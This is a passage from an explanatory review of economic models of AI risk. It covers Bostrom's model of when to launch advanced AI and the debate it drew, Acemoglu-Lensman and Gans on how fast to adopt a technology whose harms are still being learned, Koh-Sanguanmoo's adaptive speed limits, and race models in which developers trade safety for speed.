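Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives are lost for each second that humanity delays spreading to other stars. The estimate is about 10^29 if computers powered by the stars of our local supercluster of galaxies could run human minds, and still more than 10 trillion if only biological humans count.

Bostrom concluded that this is a reason to put safety first rather than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a year's delay loses less than a billionth of what the future could hold, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since 10 million is 1 percent of a billion.

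On a person-affecting view, delay does far more harm because the people who count die while it lasts. In Bostrom's 2026 model, 2.5 percent of them die each year, so a year's delay loses roughly 2.5 percent of the value of a successful launch. If the risk of launching today is 50 percent, lowering it by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about ten months.

The table shows the stopping rule's results for both views, again with a starting risk of 50 percent. For the impersonal view, a year's delay is assumed to lose a billionth of the future, plus any chance that something else destroys humanity first.

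| Yearly fall in AI risk | Existing people only | Everyone, with a 0.1% yearly extinction risk from other causes | Everyone, with no other extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch at once | 170 years | About 1,500 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 38 years | 169 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 8.4 years | 28 years |

The long waits also depend on giving distant years full weight. Bostrom allowed for some discounting in 2003, but a rate of 3 percent a year would be far too high. In the table's middle case, a planner who counted everyone, discounted at 3 percent and expected a vastly better future would launch after about 7.5 years.

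On the impersonal view, a long delay is better than a permanent ban. Bostrom's definition of existential risk includes anything that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, as never developing advanced technology would. A 1 percent chance that a pause becomes permanent would therefore be about as bad as an extra percentage point of extinction risk.

Bostrom's focus on people alive today has a precedent in *Astronomical Waste*, though Häggström finds it very uncharacteristic of him. The paper says that a person-affecting utilitarian should emphasize speed and weigh deaths from old age against the risk of extinction. This advice assumes some chance that people now alive will survive long enough to enjoy the benefits. Without that chance, extinction would deprive each of them of about 40 years of life, which Bostrom considered a disaster on roughly the scale of world poverty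 or disease.

### Future people in Jones's model

Counting future people can also make a planner bolder. Jones's adoption model, in which AI carries a one-time risk of extinction, adds up well-being across the whole population, so an extra birth counts for as much as a prevented death. But AI can change only the death rate in this model. A total utilitarian, who wants the largest possible sum of well-being, would also count any additional people AI made possible.

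With a curvature of 2 and an AI that brings infinite consumption, Jones's planner accepts a risk of up to 7.1 percent. If the AI also raised annual population growth by one percentage point, the planner would accept a risk of up to about 54 percent. Population growth offsets discounting, so the effective discount rate would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent and a successful future would be worth twice as much. If the AI raised annual population growth by almost two points, the planner would accept almost any risk.

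One way to restrain this planner is to let the value of a population rise with the logarithm of its size, so that each doubling adds the same amount. The cutoff then depends on the unit. It is about 10 percent if the planner counts individual people, but 53 percent if the planner measures population as a multiple of today's. The second version is hard to defend because the logarithm of 1 is zero, which gives today's population a value of zero.

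The 54 percent cutoff is consistent with *Astronomical Waste* because it applies to a planner who must adopt AI now or never, and refusing forever would lose all the extra people. If the same planner can wait, and research lowers a starting risk of 50 percent by a tenth each year, the best plan is to wait about 16 years, until the risk is about 9 percent.

### Who should want an earlier launch?

No single launch date suits everyone alive today. Bostrom points out that the old and the ill are less able to wait for a safer launch, and that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose.

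The stopping rule shows roughly how far apart they are. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, with no discounting. Someone who expects to live 10 more years should want a launch in about four months, when the risk is 48 percent. Someone who expects to live 60 more years should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13 percent. The real gap is probably wider, because the model overstates how many young people will die in the next few years.

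Poverty shortens the best wait, because poor people's lives would improve more after the launch. Bostrom argues that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger, which alone would favor a later launch.

All of this assumes that poor people would receive the new medicine. One commenter on Bostrom's paper imagined that only 3,000 billionaires would live to 1,400. That would raise average life expectancy by about four hours, which would justify almost no risk of extinction.

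Prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that it favors an earlier launch, although he doesn't calculate how much earlier. In the example above, if half the people have 10 years left and half have 60, the best single launch date is about 4.2 years away. Giving the first group double weight brings it forward to 2.4 years.

Giving more weight to the worse off can move the date in either direction, depending on who counts as worse off. If it is people with few years left, the old get more weight and the date moves earlier. If it is people who have lived the fewest years so far, the young get more weight. Bostrom rejects the second definition using an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at age 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible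 that the 10-year-old has the stronger claim.

Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view, on which living much past 70 adds little to a person's life. If so, the best wait would be significantly longer, because the young would be risking their most valuable years to gain years that add little. Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value another year of life, but it only weakly supports the claim that a thousandth year would be worth as much as a fiftieth.

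### Children, survival and consent

On the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's paper leaves out much of what people care about, such as their children having happy lives and the world not ending. Bostrom replied that concern for children favors a later launch but concern for aging parents favors an earlier one. His paper suggests that the two roughly cancel out. He agreed that the wish for humanity to survive needed a separate analysis, which he had set aside and might never write.

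Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued that the choice of ethical view determines the answer before the modelling starts. He said that earlier generations following the same reasoning would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

Bostrom answered that he treats the person-affecting view as one caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where several ethical views share influence over a decision. He does not endorse it as the whole truth. If ethics is complicated, he thinks it makes sense to study one part at a time, as his earlier papers did with the impersonal view. He added that governments behave more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

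Habryka accepted that governments care less about future people, but pointed out that this is very different from being indifferent to extinction. He is right, and the difference greatly changes the best launch date. Suppose a planner values humanity's survival as much as giving every living person another 1,400 years of life. In the standard example, with a 50 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 9.4 years to 17, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6 percent to about 8 percent. The later date shortens existing people's life expectancy by only about 6 percent. If survival counts for ten times as much, the best wait is 39 years.

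Studying one ethical view at a time is therefore reasonable, but a planner who wants to combine several views needs to know both the best date on each view and how much worse other dates are on that view.

Another commenter tested the 97 percent figure from the go/no-go calculation by imagining an AI that would certainly kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. The calculation treats this as equal to a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the certain death of 97 percent, because the survivors could rebuild, yet most people would find it horrifying. Bostrom replied that the figure does not mean such a risk is acceptable. He also suggested that deliberately killing people may be worse than letting a risky technology go ahead, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes.

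Häggström's objection about consent doesn't depend on the numbers in the model. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. In the forum discussion, Bostrom said that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but that an analysis of the risks can still help the patient choose. But unlike surgery, which a patient can refuse, a launch would endanger even the people who had refused it.

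### The case for putting existing people first

In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer defends the view that the morality of an act depends entirely on how it affects particular people. A drowning stranger has a complaint against someone who fails to help, but if nobody creates a happy person, no such person exists to complain. *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* sets out this intuition and an opposing one, that future lives could contain the same joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives valuable.

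One commenter on Bostrom's paper went further than Bostrom and argued that policy should usually put the billions of people alive today first. The commenter wrote that a pause would probably do them grave harm by delaying medical progress. Defenders of this position also say that most people already live by something like it. They point to falling birth rates, slow action on climate change, and a survey in which people asked directly did not find human extinction uniquely bad.

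This is reasonable evidence that most people give the distant future low priority, but it doesn't show that they give humanity's survival no weight. The 17-year example above shows that even a limited weight can change the best date a lot.

### Will people treat the results as advice?

Häggström calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown any reckless policy others draw from the paper. Häggström says he has nightmares about policymakers reading it. Kulveit expected people to quote the surgery comparison and "swift to harbor" as vague support for acceleration.

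Bostrom conceded that this was plausible, and said the same was true of much of his other work. The economics blog Marginal Revolution had reposted his abstract in February 2026. It mentions the person-affecting stance but leaves out his disclaimer about policy, so a reader who saw only the abstract could easily take it as advice.

### Values or parameters?

Better evidence about AI could settle some of these disputes, such as how quickly safety work lowers the risk, how many people would die during a delay, or whether poor countries would get the new medicine. It could not settle whether people who may never exist should count, how much weight the worse off deserve, or whose consent a launch needs. Surveys can help show how much people care about humanity's survival, but they cannot determine whether policy should follow those preferences.

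How much the disagreement about values matters also depends on the size of the risk and how fast it falls. If the risk today is 1 percent and falls by a tenth each year, a planner who counts only existing people launches at once. A planner who also counts future people, and faces a 0.1 percent yearly chance of extinction from other causes, waits about seven months. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent a year, the first planner still launches at once, but the second waits 170 years.

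## How fast to adopt a technology whose harms are still being learned

Bostrom's planner launches AI for everyone on one date, and Jones's planner switches it on for the whole economy. A society can also let some industries use a new technology while others keep the old one and wait for evidence about the harms. It then has to decide what share of the economy should use the technology and how quickly that share should grow.

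Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, work out the best adoption path when nobody yet knows whether the technology is dangerous. They mostly consider disasters short of extinction, such as mass unemployment, disinformation that harms democracy, and AI-aided cyberattacks that disrupt production.

### An old technology and a risky new one

The economy has many sectors, and each one uses either the old technology or the new one. The model has these ingredients:

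- QO and QN are the qualities of the old and new technologies. They grow at the rates gO and gN, and the new one grows faster.
- μ (mu) is the probability that the new technology can cause a disaster at all. If it can, the disaster strikes at a rate of λ (lambda) a year.
- δ is now the yearly damage in a sector that still uses the new technology after a disaster, as a multiple of QN. Damage grows with QN because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.
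- η is now the probability that a sector already using the new technology cannot go back.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the last point with schools. Once chatbots are part of secondary education, it may be impossible to remove them, even if they turn out to harm learning.

Each year without a disaster is mild evidence that the technology is safe. By Bayes' rule, it multiplies the odds that a disaster is possible by e^(−λ), where λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would strike if one were possible. Suppose the starting probability is 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1, and λ is 0.1. After ten years without a disaster, the odds are 0.37 to 1, a probability of about 27 percent. If λ were 0.01, or one disaster a century on average, the same ten years would lower the probability only to about 48 percent.

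The planner learns by waiting, because evidence arrives over time no matter how few sectors use the technology. The planner gives up output while waiting.

### When a sector should switch

If α measures how well the new technology suits a sector and ρ is the discount rate, the sector should switch as soon as

αQN − QO > μλη × [QO/(ρ − gO) + (δ − α)QN/(ρ − gN)].

The left side is the extra output from switching now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance of a disaster that traps the sector. The term in brackets is the loss from being trapped, which is the old output the sector can no longer produce plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

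In the main example, the old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. The probability that a disaster is possible starts at 20 percent, and if one is possible, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using the new technology could not go back to the old one, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The table gives the dates that follow from the switching rule if no disaster happens.

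| Growth of new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they could do with the technology. Each sector switches once, when the remaining danger is low enough given its potential damage, so the sectors that could do the least damage switch first. If every sector could do the same damage, they would all switch at the same time.

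The path is also convex, so adoption speeds up. At 2.6 percent growth, the first half of the sectors take 17 years to switch and the second half take 8. Expected damage is proportional to μ, so when μ halves, a sector that could do about twice as much net damage becomes acceptable. Late in the process, μ halves roughly every 14 years, and more sectors become acceptable with each halving than with the last. This shape depends on sectors differing in the damage they could do. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Online Appendix*, find that if sectors differ only in how productive the new technology is, learning tends to make adoption slow down over time.

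Adoption starts slowly in the example because the new technology is no better than the old one at first. If it started 20 percent better and grew by 2.6 percent, the first sector would adopt in year 3 instead of year 18, and the last in year 35 instead of year 43. The example's dates are therefore a poor guide to a technology that is already much better than what it replaces.

### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

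It can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it grows faster. Damage grows with the technology, so it rises each year in a trapped sector. Suppose a sector's yearly damage initially exceeds its output by twice QN. At 2.6 percent growth, the present value of that excess is about 143 times QN. At 3.8 percent it is 1,000 times QN, because the damage grows almost as fast as the planner discounts it. Faster growth also means that delay gives up a smaller share of the benefits, since most of them lie far in the future.

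Early on, faster growth has an opposing effect because the new technology surpasses the old one sooner. Its first sector therefore adopts in year 9, compared with year 18 for the slower-growing technology. The slower-growing technology overtakes it in adoption around year 22.

The result is more fragile than the example suggests, because the 3.8 percent growth rate is only just below the 4 percent discount rate. With a 5 percent discount rate, the same rule gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster-growing technology and 36 for the slower-growing one, so the order reverses. The model also requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so with a 4 percent discount rate it does not apply to the 10 percent growth that Jones considers.

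The result also depends on the kind of harm. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth always favors faster adoption if damage stays constant while the technology improves, or in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output. They argue that many of the feared harms of AI grow with its capabilities, which seems right for cyberattacks and disinformation. This is less obvious for weaker learning in schools, since a better chatbot might also be a better tutor.

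### Why firms adopt too fast, and why one rule may not fix it

A private firm gains all the extra output from the new technology but bears only part of the damage, so it uses the same switching rule with a smaller δ and adopts too early. In one illustration, firms act as though the damage were the square root of its true value, so firms in a sector that could do damage of 4 treat it as 2. All sectors then adopt by about year 31 instead of year 43 at 2.6 percent growth, and by about year 40 instead of year 59 at 3.8 percent.

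A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector. The right tax equals the expected damage that the firm ignores:

μλη × (δ − γ)QN/(ρ − gN),

where γ is the damage that the firm bears itself. For the sector that treats damage of 4 as 2, with 2.6 percent growth, the tax starts at 71 percent of what the sector could produce with the new technology. After 20 quiet years it is down to 30 percent.

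A uniform tax across sectors can delay adoption, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, so those whose firms bear the least damage themselves still go first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-made disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Social media should then be among the last sectors to adopt, but under any uniform tax it would be among the first. A uniform tax can produce the best outcome only if the sectors most dangerous to society are also the ones where firms have the most to lose.

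Acemoglu and Lensman consider a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-damage sectors adopt the technology freely and bans it in the others until a set date. They prove that some sandbox always does better than no regulation when firms bear less than the full damage. In the working-paper version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) also study the extreme case where firms would adopt in exactly the wrong order. In that case, the best uniform tax keeps every sector from adopting until a single date, when they all adopt together. A simple ban could do this just as well. Combining a tax with a sandbox is generally better than using either alone.

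All of these policies require the government to know roughly how much damage each sector could do. That is hard to estimate before a disaster has happened, although regulators can often tell that the technology could do more damage in a power grid than in a photo editor.

### When only use reveals the harm

If people discover AI's harms only by using it, slowing adoption also delays the evidence. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2025) concludes that learning by use generally favors faster adoption, especially if society can reverse it. The case for waiting is stronger if evidence about harms arrives even without use, an assumption Gans questions.

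The model in an earlier manuscript, Gans (2024), has two periods. Using AI throughout the economy brings a benefit b in each period, and if AI is harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful and a share x of the economy uses it in the first period, the planner finds out with probability x, so only full use is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful.

The table shows what share of the economy should use AI in the first period if the benefit is 1, the damage is 3 and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. The results for learning by waiting also assume that researchers would detect a real harm half the time. Two of the manuscript's thresholds are higher than its payoffs imply, so the table's results are calculated directly from the payoffs.

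| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by waiting, adoption irreversible | Learning by use, adoption reversible | Learning by use, adoption irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | All | All | All | All |
| 30% | All | None | All | 59% |
| 35% | None | None | All | 46% |
| 40% | None | None | All | None |
| 50% | None | None | None | None |

At a 40 percent chance of harm, using AI throughout the economy has an expected loss of 0.2 in the first period. But if adoption is reversible, the planner can drop AI in the second period if it proves harmful or keep it if it proves safe, and that option is worth 0.54. The planner therefore gains by adopting AI everywhere to find out whether it is harmful.

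If adoption is irreversible, learning about harms through use leads the planner to adopt AI in part of the economy rather than all or none of it. At a 30 percent chance of harm, a planner who would otherwise adopt AI everywhere adopts it in 59 percent of the economy. At 35 percent, a planner who would otherwise not adopt it at all does so in 46 percent. If they could learn by waiting instead, both planners would wait for evidence before deciding.

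The advice to adopt everywhere depends on evidence growing in proportion to use. If a trial in 5 percent of the economy revealed whether the technology was harmful, a planner who faced a 50 percent chance of harm would lose only 0.025 on the trial and gain an expected 0.45 from the knowledge. Gans's own policy advice is closer to running such a trial. In a magazine article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), he recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage.

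In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a two-stage rule. The regulator first decides whether to release an algorithm at once or test it in a sandbox, which is a limited trial. After a test, the regulator either releases the algorithm or withdraws it. They find that this rule achieves the best outcome for society, but a tax on expected harm does not, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator cannot see what each developer believes.

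### Which kind of learning applies?

Gans suggests that we can learn about a product's harms without deploying it when it behaves the same way in the laboratory as in the world. Regulators rely on this for drugs, building materials and many other physical products. It works less well when the harm depends on how people respond. A short test of a new social media algorithm might reveal no problems, even if the algorithm changes people's behavior once millions use it. In schools, AI might discourage students by making assessment harder or help them by tutoring them individually, and a laboratory test could not easily show which effect would be larger.

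Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can gradually recognize many misuses before adoption is widespread. They accept that early use might also teach society about the harms, or add to them. Both can be true, because researchers can find a security flaw in a laboratory, while the effects on a generation of students take years of real use to appear. A single adoption speed for AI would therefore be a mistake even if AI could do equal damage in every sector.

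Both kinds of learning are less reliable when the technology keeps changing. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, μ refers to one fixed question, and quiet years count as evidence about it however much the technology has improved since. But ten quiet years with chatbots are much weaker evidence about an AI that can run a company or design a virus. Each large advance might require raising μ again, which would slow adoption, and the model leaves this effect out.

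### A speed limit for a regulator who does not know how learning works

A regulator may not know which kind of learning applies, or what an AI company has found out privately. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for policies that do well in the worst case, whatever the company learns. They find that a tax that rises steadily with development can fail badly. If the harms are rare and extreme, each stretch without a disaster makes the company a little more optimistic. It may stay just optimistic enough to continue when the regulator, with the same evidence, would stop. A hard cap prevents this, but below the cap the company should face no extra tax for going further, so that it stops early only because of what it has learned.

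In that paper, learning comes mainly from development itself. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by use. In each period, a company chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. Scale could mean the size of the most advanced models or how widely people use them. The company knows at least as much as a regulator does, and it is more willing to gamble because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm.

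The proposed policy is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company can scale up in each period. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own evidence. It updates the cap as it learns from the scale already reached and from the passage of time. The cap can rise after good news and freeze after bad news, but it can't fall, because nobody can undo the scaling.

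Suppose that a technology used at full scale is worth 1 a year if it is safe and causes society a loss of 2 a year if it is harmful, and that it has a 70 percent chance of being safe. The example covers two years, and the second counts 0.9 times as much as the first.

- **Learning by waiting.** Everyone finds out the truth after a year, at any scale. Going to full scale at once is worth 0.19 to society, while waiting is worth 0.63. The cap is therefore zero in the first year, and it rises to full scale in the second only if the technology is safe. A company that bore half the harm would value going ahead at 0.76, so without the cap it would not wait.
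- **Learning by use.** The truth comes out only if the technology reaches at least a tenth of full scale. The cap is then a tenth in the first year. In the second it either rises to full scale or stays at a tenth. This plan is worth about 0.59.

### What the speed limit guarantees

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, under the speed limit, society can expect to do at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself, whatever the company learns privately and however much it likes risk. No policy can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that the regulator does not, in which case society can do no better than the regulator's own best plan.

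The company's private knowledge can only help, because the company is assumed to be more willing to gamble than society is. It would go slower than the cap only if it knew of a good reason to stop or to keep its options open, and that reason would be even stronger for society.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the regulator's own evidence. If the regulator in the example learned nothing during the first year, its own best plan would be to go to full scale immediately, and the guarantee would fall from 0.63 to 0.19. A regulator with no technical staff could follow the policy perfectly and still permit something reckless.

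Other policies offer the same guarantee, such as a speed limit with a bonus for companies that reach it. But a company might continue after bad news to earn the bonus, so at some point the regulator would do better to cancel it. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when there are finitely many possible scales, the plain adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both offers this guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to replace it partway through. It can therefore work without a binding promise about future policy, which is useful in practice because one government can rarely bind the next.

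The result also holds if waiting makes the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo let a harmful technology become safe over time, for example through safety research, and assume that this is less likely at larger scales. The regulator's own plan then includes the value of buying time, and the speed limit follows from that plan as before.

### What the regulator has to observe

The regulator needs to measure the scale of the technology at every date, gather its own evidence about harm, and stop a company that reaches the cap, but it doesn't need to know what the company believes or how it learns. Computing power used in training is one possible measure of scale, but it would miss any gains in capability that a company made without using more of it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to enforce them. Their model has only one company, so it doesn't cover a rival outside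 the regulator's reach.

A speed limit caps scale, unlike a risk ceiling, which caps the danger a developer may create. A regulator can measure scale more directly than danger, but to set the limit it still has to judge how dangerous each scale is.

### Harms that are irreversible the first time

The models of gradual adoption work best when early harm is small. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, nobody can scale the technology back down, but harm grows smoothly with scale, so a small trial does little damage. But some harms might be irreversible the first time they happen, such as an engineered virus escaping or people permanently losing control of an AI.

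Suppose that, in the example above, any use of a harmful technology causes the full damage of 2 a year from then on. A trial at a tenth of full scale is then worth −0.44, because it risks all the harm for a tenth of the first year's benefit. Going straight to full scale is still worth 0.19, and not building is worth zero. If only use can reveal the harm, the choice is again between building and not building, and a slightly lower chance of safety would make not building the better option. If waiting also provides evidence, waiting is the best plan and is again worth 0.63.

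Acemoglu and Lensman's model fits a harm like extinction even less well. In the model, a sector that has not adopted the technology escapes the damage, and the chance of a disaster does not depend on how many sectors have adopted. Extinction would affect every sector, so delaying adoption in some of them would help only if it made the disaster less likely.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training the most powerful AI looks premature in hindsight, because stronger systems have since caused no significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. But with the 50 percent starting probability of danger and the disaster rate of 0.1 a year used earlier, three years without a disaster lower the probability of danger only to about 43 percent. For a harm that could happen only once, useful evidence has to come from somewhere safer than full use, such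 as the safety tests in Bostrom's last model or near misses with weaker systems.

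## Races in which developers choose how much safety to give up

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit has to restrain only one company. When several companies or countries compete, each can improve its chance of winning by taking fewer precautions, and the danger depends on how much safety they are willing to give up. Much of the later work builds on the model in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

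Each team in the model has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds advanced AI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

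### How a lead buys safety

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The second team then compares two payoffs:

- Overtaking gives it about s − Δ, the chance that its own hurried AI works.
- Staying behind gives it (1 − e) × s, the value of a rival's success times the chance of that success.

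Staying behind is at least as good as long as s is no more than Δ/e. The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

s = Δ/e,

or full safety if the lead is larger than the enmity.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. To draw level, the second team would have to cut its own safety to 0.2. Its payoff would then be 0.2, the same as if it let the leader win (0.5 × 0.4). If enmity were 0.25, the leader could raise its safety to 0.8.

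The formula implies that teams that are exactly level give up all their safety, making a disaster certain, even if they barely mind losing to each other. The higher score always wins, so a team that is level with its rivals can win the whole prize with the slightest cut in safety.

### Teams, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the chance of disaster before anyone knows how capable the teams will be. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is 1, the weakest possible team could match the strongest by dropping all its precautions. If μ is 2, skill matters more, and doing so would close only half the gap. The table applies their formulas to cases where teams know nobody's capability (not even their own), only their own, or everybody's.

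| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability (μ) | Know nobody's | Know only their own | Know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity of 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

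The race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or each other's strength. A team that doesn't know its own strength has to choose one level of safety for every situation it might be in. Cutting safety would make it faster, but in many of those situations the extra speed wouldn't change the outcome, while the extra danger would apply every time it won. Once a team knows where it stands, it can limit its safety cuts to situations where the gain outweighs the added danger.

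When a team already knows its own capability, learning its rival's can lead it to choose more safety or less. Suppose enmity is 1, μ = 2, and the two teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. If each team knows only its own capability, the stronger one assumes it is probably well ahead and chooses a safety of 0.95. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one sees that its rival is just behind and cuts its safety to 0.1. But if the capabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the stronger team learns that its rival is far behind and raises its safety from 0.45 to 0.8.

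In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI was or which approach would work. That is much less true of today's companies, which can compare their released models directly. They know less about their rivals' unreleased models, and Fudenberg and Koh include this gap in their model. The last two columns of the table are therefore the relevant ones now, and neither is consistently safer.

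### When the better team can lose

In *Racing to the Precipice* the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep the same choice of safety from 0 to 1 but add luck. Two states compete, and a state whose score is higher by d wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−md)),

where e is here the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive small leads are. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 percent chance of winning. At m = 20 it gives 88 percent. As m grows without limit, the result approaches Armstrong's race.

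Luck removes the certain disaster between level rivals. Suppose both choose safety s and one of them cuts it by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by m/4 times the cut, and winning instead of losing is worth enmity × s. Against that, it would have won half the time anyway, and its AI is now less safe when it does. The two effects balance when

s = 2 / (m × enmity),

with a maximum of 1. At an enmity of 0.9, level rivals choose a safety of 0.74 if m is 3, 0.37 if m is 6 and 0.11 if m is 20.

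This changes the effect of information. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart, which makes the race safer, or close together, which makes both give up more safety. If luck matters a lot, close rivals give up less safety, and the first effect is larger. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, with enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than each state knowing only its own until m reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. As in Armstrong's model, it is never safer for states to know only their own capability than to know nothing.

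The nuclear missile race of the 1950s shows how secrecy can make a race worse. The Soviet Union exaggerated its arsenal, and by 1957 the US Air Force believed it was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly in response. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this with the space race, where a public Soviet success led the United States, a close rival, to hurry. They picked both illustrations to match the model, and nobody has a way to measure m for AI. The value of m may also change during a race, and they expect it to be low while researchers are still searching for an approach that works and higher once the remaining steps are clear.

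Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's precautions affect the risk, since losing programs run dangerous tests too. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, each state chooses 45 percent less safety than when only the winner's counts, unless it previously had more than enough incentive to choose full safety. Taking precautions still slows a state down just as much, but much of its protection now depends on its rival.

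### When waiting brings knowledge

A team in these one-shot races cannot delay its decision until it knows more. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets two states decide each period whether to deploy a technology or wait. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance per period of moving up. A state that reaches the top level has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. A state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better. It therefore chooses when to deploy and which of a few versions to use, rather than a continuous level of safety.

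Stafford and colleagues find that making the technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one example, one state starts a level ahead, enmity is 0.3, and deploying a version one step below the best available carries a 5 percent risk. The risk of deploying the best available version varies across the table. Stafford and colleagues report how the states behave, and the overall chances of disaster can be calculated from their inputs.

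| Risk of deploying the best version | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | Both deploy their best versions at once | 17% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a weaker version and the laggard waits; if it catches up, both deploy their best | 9% |
| 22% | Both wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy weaker versions | 4% |

Research that cut the risk of the best version from 22 percent to 16 percent would more than quadruple the overall danger, because both states would stop waiting. Binder's anxious government responded to a new safety technique in the same way. Cutting the risk well below 16 percent would start to bring the danger back down.

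This result depends heavily on the value of waiting. In the model, the states eventually master the technology completely just by waiting, so any improvement that leads them to deploy early makes them give up the chance of a perfectly safe technology. If some danger remained however long they waited, waiting would be worth less and safer versions would be more beneficial. The results also assume that the states settle on the safest pattern of behavior that is stable for both, which hostile governments may fail to do.

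A close race can be safer or more dangerous than an uneven one. In the middle row of the table, the laggard holds back because it is unlikely to win, and if it catches up, the chance of disaster rises from 9 percent to 19 percent. But if enmity is high and the laggard is reasonably capable, it takes more risks while it is behind and becomes more careful once it draws level. Greater enmity is the only factor in Stafford and colleagues' model that never lowers the danger. They think Britain would be unlikely to take big risks to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might.

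Rivalry can also make developers wait too long. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms deploy AI whose safety is uncertain. A first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy too early, especially if their technologies are similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from a rival's experiment without risking its own business, and then the firms deploy less than would be best for them jointly.

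### Do more rivals make the race more dangerous?

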